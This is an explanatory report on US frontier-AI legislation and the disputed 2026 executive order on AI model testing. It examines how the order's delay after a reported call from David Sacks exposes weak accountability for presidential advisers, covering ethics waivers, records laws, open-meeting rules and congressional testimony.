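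The most disputed part of the bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic AI risks. It is aimed at the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Developers would have one set of rules, and the federal rules would be tougher in several respects. But if the new office were slow or short of money, the states could no longer make up for it with their own rules.

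Other proposals overlap with it:

- Senators Ted Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar have discussed a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable precautions and could send in government auditors. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that they were also considering a role for federal courts when the government wants to block a model. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the draft would override state laws too.
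- Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch bill would allow penalties of up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency shutdown order. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill* says it would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, from companies earning at least $500 million a year from them.
- A text from the House Science Committee (2026) would write the Commerce Department's testing centre into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. This would make the centre harder to abolish, though it would not by itself force companies to submit their models.

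None of these had become law by 4 December. The Science Committee approved 11 bills from the wider package in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, when Obernolte still hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, so he might veto a bill that reached him.

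The November elections changed the prospects for legislation by giving Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. They won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a Politico report that Trahan was by then rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than its own rules. The new version would also require more incident reporting, and audits of AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January will have to start again in the next one.

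## Who holds the advisers to account?

Until Congress passes a law like the FRONTIER Act, federal AI policy will depend heavily on what advisers tell the president in private. In May 2026, a single phone call reportedly led President Trump to postpone signing his testing order, Executive Order 14409, hours before he was due to do so. He signed a slightly different version 12 days later.

### The order Trump put off

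Officials had negotiated the order for months and consulted many executives. On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to a signing ceremony the next afternoon. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), an essay in the legal publication Lawfare.

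David Sacks, the former AI czar who by then co-chaired PCAST, the president's council of outside advisers, had called Trump that morning. The fullest account is Politico's *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026), which relies on a senior White House official and two other people, all unnamed. Sacks had helped review the order that week, and officials believed he would support it. On Wednesday night he began voicing concern that a voluntary review could become mandatory. He then called Trump "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included, and derailed it", the official said. Sacks reportedly told Trump that companies were already cooperating and that government reviews would slow them down in the race with China. He did not respond to Politico's request for comment.

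Other people may have influenced Trump. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also spoke to him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk denied responsibility, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* Four people told Politico that the delay was partly because some chief executives could not attend at short notice.

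Trump is the only participant who explained the decision on the record at the time. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. This closely matches what Sacks reportedly told him, but one of Axios's sources said Trump "just hates regulation", so he may not have needed much persuading.

### What changed before the signing

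Trump signed the order on 2 June without a ceremony. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) described the order's text as nearly identical to the leaked May draft.

| Point | May draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before trusted partners receive a model | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Commerce Department's part in designing the system | Officials consult the head of NIST, its standards institute | Officials consult the commerce secretary, through the head of NIST |
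| Decision on which models are covered | National Security Agency | National Security Agency |
| Taking part | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Mandatory licences | Not authorised | Not authorised |

Alder, the invented developer, plans to give its model Heron to trusted partners on 1 March 2027. Under the draft, the government could have had access from 1 December 2026. Under the shorter period, it could have access from 30 January 2027, 60 days later. Industry officials had asked for a 14-day period, so the companies got most of the reduction they wanted.

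The change was smaller for the Commerce Department because its agency NIST was already in the draft. The consultation could previously have gone straight to one of Secretary Howard Lutnick's subordinates, but now it had to include him.

A source told Axios that Sacks had secured the 30-day limit and kept the framework voluntary while others pushed for a mandatory one (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). The partisan site NewsBusters reported that Sacks publicly praised the signed order because it "expressly forbids" a new licensing system (*Sacks Sets Record Straight*, 2026). But the draft had contained the same prohibition. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance who now works for the lobbying firm BGR, thought Sacks had won the battle over the delay but "lost the war", because Trump signed practically the same document.

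### The split among the advisers

The dispute continued after the signing. The Wall Street Journal reported in September, in an article published by Hindustan Times, that then-chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and then-National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross often pushed for more scrutiny of AI companies. Sacks, Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of Nvidia urged Trump to keep a light touch. Most of this account comes from people the Journal did not name.

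Unnamed officials told Politico that a third group, around Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, wanted "greater barriers" around powerful models so that China could not take them, according to Raw Story's *West Wing hit by 3-way schism*. Sacks also had allies inside the government. Semafor, also citing unnamed sources, reported that officials at the National Economic Council and staff in Vance's office sympathized with the companies' objections.

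In late summer, Demis Hassabis of Google was proposing an industry-funded body to set standards for AI developers. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Many executives liked the idea, but Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk each told Trump separately that they did not, people familiar with the matter told the Journal. Trump did not agree to set up the body, which frustrated some of his staff.

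The three executives reasonably objected that the body might concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But all three ran companies that the body might have restricted, and nobody outside these conversations could answer them because no proposal had been published.

Political donations do not neatly explain who won. Huang donated to Trump's new White House ballroom, and Meta pledged to. But Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife gave $25 million, and OpenAI had supported the May order.

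Sacks has publicly defended his position. He said in September that existing laws on fraud and defective products were largely sufficient, and that companies were responsible for keeping control of what they made. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". KUNR reported that when some company leaders called for a coordinated slowdown, he replied that they should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, told the Journal that the administration was committed to innovation, safe deployment and national security, but did not address the dispute among the advisers.

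### Sacks's investments

Some administration officials privately researched Sacks's businesses to see whether he could profit from blocking regulation, according to the Journal, which did not report what they found. Section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime for an executive-branch employee to work on a "particular matter" that would affect his own financial interests. A particular matter concerns specific people or an identifiable group, such as the makers of frontier models. The law doesn't apply to very broad policies, or to the president and vice president.

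As czar, Sacks was a "special government employee", someone expected to work for the government for no more than 130 days in any 365. He took no government salary and remained a partner at his investment firm, Craft Ventures. Section 208 applies to such employees, but the appointing official can waive it after deciding that the employee's financial interest is "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect their work.

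The White House gave Sacks two waivers in March 2025, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted the first at length in a letter to the Office of Government Ethics, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million of crypto assets, including at least $85 million of his own. His remaining private stakes in that industry were below 3.8 percent of his investments. A percentage is hard to judge without the total, which the public did not know. If he had $500 million invested, for example, 3.8 percent would be:

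0.038 × $500 million = $19 million

The White House put the AI waiver online in June 2025. Sacks was selling his holdings in companies such as xAI, Meta and Amazon, but he and his firm still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). When the advocacy group Public Citizen called on him to resign, it cited a New York Times investigation that counted at least 449 (*David Sacks’ Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve*). These counts overstate the problem somewhat, since many software companies had ties to AI by 2025, and a rule for frontier developers would barely affect most of them. Craft's stake in SpaceX is more relevant, because SpaceX merged with xAI in February 2026.

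Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" that let Sacks profit from his position. Sacks replied that the job had cost him money because he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments. He also said the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers. But in the crypto waiver, the White House wrote only that it had consulted the office and that the decision was its own. Warren asked the office what it had recommended.

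Warren and seven other members of Congress also asked Sacks how many days he had worked. Their letter, published by Senator Warren's office (2025), was dated 167 business days after Trump took office. Craft said Sacks was dividing his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under 130 days. He may well have done so, but the White House had not published a count.

Conflicts like these are common in the administration. ProPublica's *Trump Official Who Wants Data Centers on Public Lands* found in November 2026 that 380 of Trump's appointees or their spouses had financial ties to Nvidia. It focused on the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, who promotes data centres on federal land and had between $18.1 million and $64.4 million in AI companies. Burgum's department said he had met his ethics obligations. ProPublica could estimate his holdings because Senate-confirmed officials file public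 financial disclosures. Warren was still asking for Sacks's form in May 2025.

### Confirmation and testimony

Nominees for Senate-confirmed posts usually answer senators' questions at a public hearing. Michael Kratsios did so before he became director of OSTP, the White House science office. Jay Clayton appeared before the Senate Intelligence Committee on 15 July 2026, and the Senate confirmed him as Director of National Intelligence that month. Trump put him in charge of the Super Intelligence Force in October, so senators had no chance to question him for that job. AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) noted that he had no background in the technology industry. Sacks did not need Senate confirmation to serve as czar.

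After confirmation, Congress relies mainly on testimony. Agency heads testify regularly because they need money and goodwill from Congress, but White House staff usually don't testify. Presidents of both parties have claimed that Congress cannot force their closest advisers to appear at all. Judge John Bates rejected that claim in 2008, in a case about President George W. Bush's former counsel Harriet Miers, and another trial judge rejected it in 2019, in a case about Trump's former counsel Don McGahn. Both disputes settled before a higher court finally resolved the question. McGahn testified behind closed doors more than two years after the House subpoenaed him.

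Executive privilege is a narrower claim, under which an adviser may have to appear but can decline to reveal certain communications. The Supreme Court recognised it in *United States v. Nixon* (1974), although it ordered President Nixon to hand over his tapes for a criminal trial. In 1997 the federal appeals court in Washington extended the privilege to the work White House advisers do to prepare advice, even if the president never sees that work.

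A House committee could ask Kratsios how OSTP spends its money and expect an answer. If it asked what he told Trump about the 90-day window, he could cite his other post, as Assistant to the President, and claim privilege. Clayton must keep the congressional intelligence committees informed about intelligence activities, but advice on how OpenAI should report incidents does not clearly count as one.

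Democrats will find it easier to question White House advisers from January, when they take control of both chambers. Warren and her colleagues could only write letters to Sacks, whereas a committee chair can usually issue a subpoena. Enforcing a subpoena is harder because the Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute someone for contempt of Congress.

### Who can read the records?

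The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency. In *Soucie v. David* (1971), two citizens wanted an expert report on a proposed supersonic airliner from the office that preceded OSTP. The appeals court in Washington ruled that the office was an agency because it evaluated federal research programmes as well as advising the president. OSTP accepts requests under the act today. In 2016 the same court held that OSTP could not refuse a request simply because John Holdren, then its director, had kept the requested emails in a private account.

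The act does not cover the president's immediate staff. It also did not cover a task force on deregulation that President Reagan had set up under Vice President George H. W. Bush. In *Meyer v. Bush* (1993), the appeals court decided that the task force was not an agency, after considering how close it was to the president, how much power he had given it and whether it had its own structure. Most of its members were cabinet secretaries who were helping the president alongside their other jobs.

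The Super Intelligence Force looks very similar, so a request for its records would probably fail. Someone could ask Clayton's intelligence office for its copies, but much of what that office holds is classified. Even OSTP can withhold trade secrets and most internal advice.

In March 2025 Judge Christopher Cooper found that Elon Musk's cost-cutting office was probably an agency, because it seemed to exercise substantial power of its own. The Supreme Court later restricted the evidence he could demand about how the office worked. If other courts follow Cooper's reasoning, a task force that only advises can keep its records private, but may lose that protection once it starts giving orders to agencies.

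The Presidential Records Act of 1978 requires White House staff who are not covered by the Freedom of Information Act to preserve their records for the National Archives. The public can request those records starting five years after a president leaves office, which for Trump means January 2034, and he can keep confidential advice closed until 2041. The act is therefore useful to historians and perhaps to later investigators, but not to a voter or a rival company in 2026.

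On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the Presidential Records Act unconstitutional, arguing that it increased Congress's power at the expense of the executive's independence, according to CBS News' *Justice Department says law requiring president to turn over records*. Just Security's *The Presidential Records Act is Constitutional* replied that presidents had traditionally complied without serious objection. On 20 May Judge Bates, who had also decided the Miers case, ruled that the White House must continue to comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026). American Oversight, one of the groups that sued, said his order covered all of the president's advisers.

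Sacks reportedly made his call the following morning. The act would protect a log of the call and any notes a White House employee took. If nobody took notes, there may be no record of what he said.

### Open meetings

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers groups of outsiders who give the government collective advice. They must normally announce their meetings, let the public attend, keep minutes and have a fair balance of viewpoints, though they can close a meeting to discuss secrets. PCAST comes under the act, so its AI study should leave more of a public record than most White House work.

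The act applies to the committee, however, so it does not cover a phone call from one member to the president. Sacks, Zuckerberg and Huang, all members of PCAST, each lobbied Trump on AI in 2026 without involving the council.

The 1972 act exempts groups made up entirely of full-time federal officials. In 2005 the appeals court in Washington applied this exemption to Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, although environmental groups alleged that industry lobbyists had taken part. The court held that outsiders count as members only if they have a vote or a veto over the group's decisions. Sacks and Condoleezza Rice take part in the Super Intelligence Force from outside the government. The task force can meet in private if they only offer opinions, but there is a good argument that it must follow the act if they vote. It is unclear from public accounts whether they do.

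### Courts and inspectors general

Courts can review what an agency does on an adviser's recommendation, as they did when Anthropic challenged the Pentagon. They have much less power to review the recommendation itself. For example, a bank that hoped the May order would give it early access to new models could not have sued over Trump's decision to delay the order, because nobody has a legal right to an executive order.

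Inspectors general investigate waste and misconduct inside agencies and report to both Congress and the agency's head. The Commerce Department's inspector general could examine why the department's AI testing centre stopped publishing its findings, but OSTP and the president's personal staff have no inspector general.

The intelligence agencies have an inspector general who can investigate Clayton's office. Clayton can stop an investigation to protect vital national security interests, but he must give the intelligence committees his reasons within seven days. The president can also dismiss inspectors general. Trump removed about 17 in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice required by law. A judge found that Trump had broken the law but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

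### How the checks apply to three advisers

The table compares Kratsios, Sacks during his time as czar, and Clayton.

| Check | Kratsios, OSTP director | Sacks, outside AI czar until March 2026 | Clayton, intelligence director and task force leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict-of-interest crime | Applies | Applied, apart from what the two waivers allowed | Applies |
| Public financial disclosure | Yes | Form not public when Warren asked in May 2025 | Yes |
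| Senate confirmation | Yes | No | As intelligence director only |
| Testimony | Normal for OSTP's work; privilege likely for advice to Trump | White House could claim immunity | Normal for intelligence; uncertain for the task force |
| Freedom of Information Act | Covers OSTP | Did not cover him as White House staff | Covers his intelligence office; probably not the task force |
| Presidential Records Act | Covers his work as Trump's assistant | Covered his White House work | Probably covers the task force |
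| Open-meeting rules | Cover PCAST, which he co-chairs | Covered only his work on PCAST | Only if outsiders are full members of the task force |
| Inspector general | None | None | One for his intelligence office |

Kratsios faces the most checks on his AI work because Congress created his office. Clayton faces nearly as many, but several of them apply only to his intelligence job. If he wrote to Anthropic on the task force's behalf about a security incident, Congress and the public would find that letter much harder to obtain than one from OSTP.

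Sacks faced the fewest checks as czar, and he had left that post by the time of the May call. Members of councils like PCAST are usually special government employees, so section 208 can apply to their official work. But Sacks, like Zuckerberg and Musk, could argue that he called Trump as a private citizen, and a president may take calls from anyone.

Conflict-of-interest law also leaves Sacks's colleagues outside the government free to campaign. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, found that two of the three directors of a political group that campaigns against AI regulation were senior executives at Craft.

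### "AI Governance by Phone Call"

Frazier and Rozenshtein argued in an essay five days after the cancelled ceremony that the draft was about as mild as a federal response to frontier models could be, since most of it directed the government to improve its own defences. Their larger complaint was that the White House had no reliable way to settle disagreements about AI, so policy depended on whoever had spoken to Trump last.

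They thought the draft was worthwhile despite its drawbacks, which included later releases for participating developers, possible favouritism in choosing trusted partners and the risk of a mandatory scheme later. Without an order, they argued, the government would still get access to models, but through private arrangements with no stable rules. When a serious threat came, the White House would improvise under pressure and probably overreach. They wanted Congress to provide stable rules.

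Events have partly supported them. Trump signed nearly the same text a week later, so the officials who had worked on it for months mostly got their way. But ten days after the signing, before the order's testing framework was ready, Lutnick gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to cut off foreign users of its newest models. That was close to the improvised response they had predicted.

Rozenshtein was a full-time professor when he published the essay. He has since joined Anthropic and is on leave from the University of Minnesota, according to his author's note in Lawfare. The essay's arguments do not depend on his current employer, but Anthropic has a stake in the subject and publicly supported the signed order.

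The main reply to this critique is that a president is entitled to confidential advice. In the Nixon case, the Supreme Court reasoned that people may be less candid if they expect their words to become public. A president may also need to hear from someone who disagrees with his staff. Wiles and Bessent had spent months on the order and wanted it signed, so they were not the best people to tell Trump what was wrong with it. On this view, Trump himself must answer for the decision, and he explained it to reporters the same day.

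That is a good reason to keep the content of a conversation secret, but a weaker reason to hide who took part or what they own, since neither fact reveals the advice. President Biden's White House published most of its visitor logs, which named visitors without disclosing what they discussed. A visitor log would not have included Sacks's call, but the White House could keep a similar list of calls from outside advisers with AI investments.
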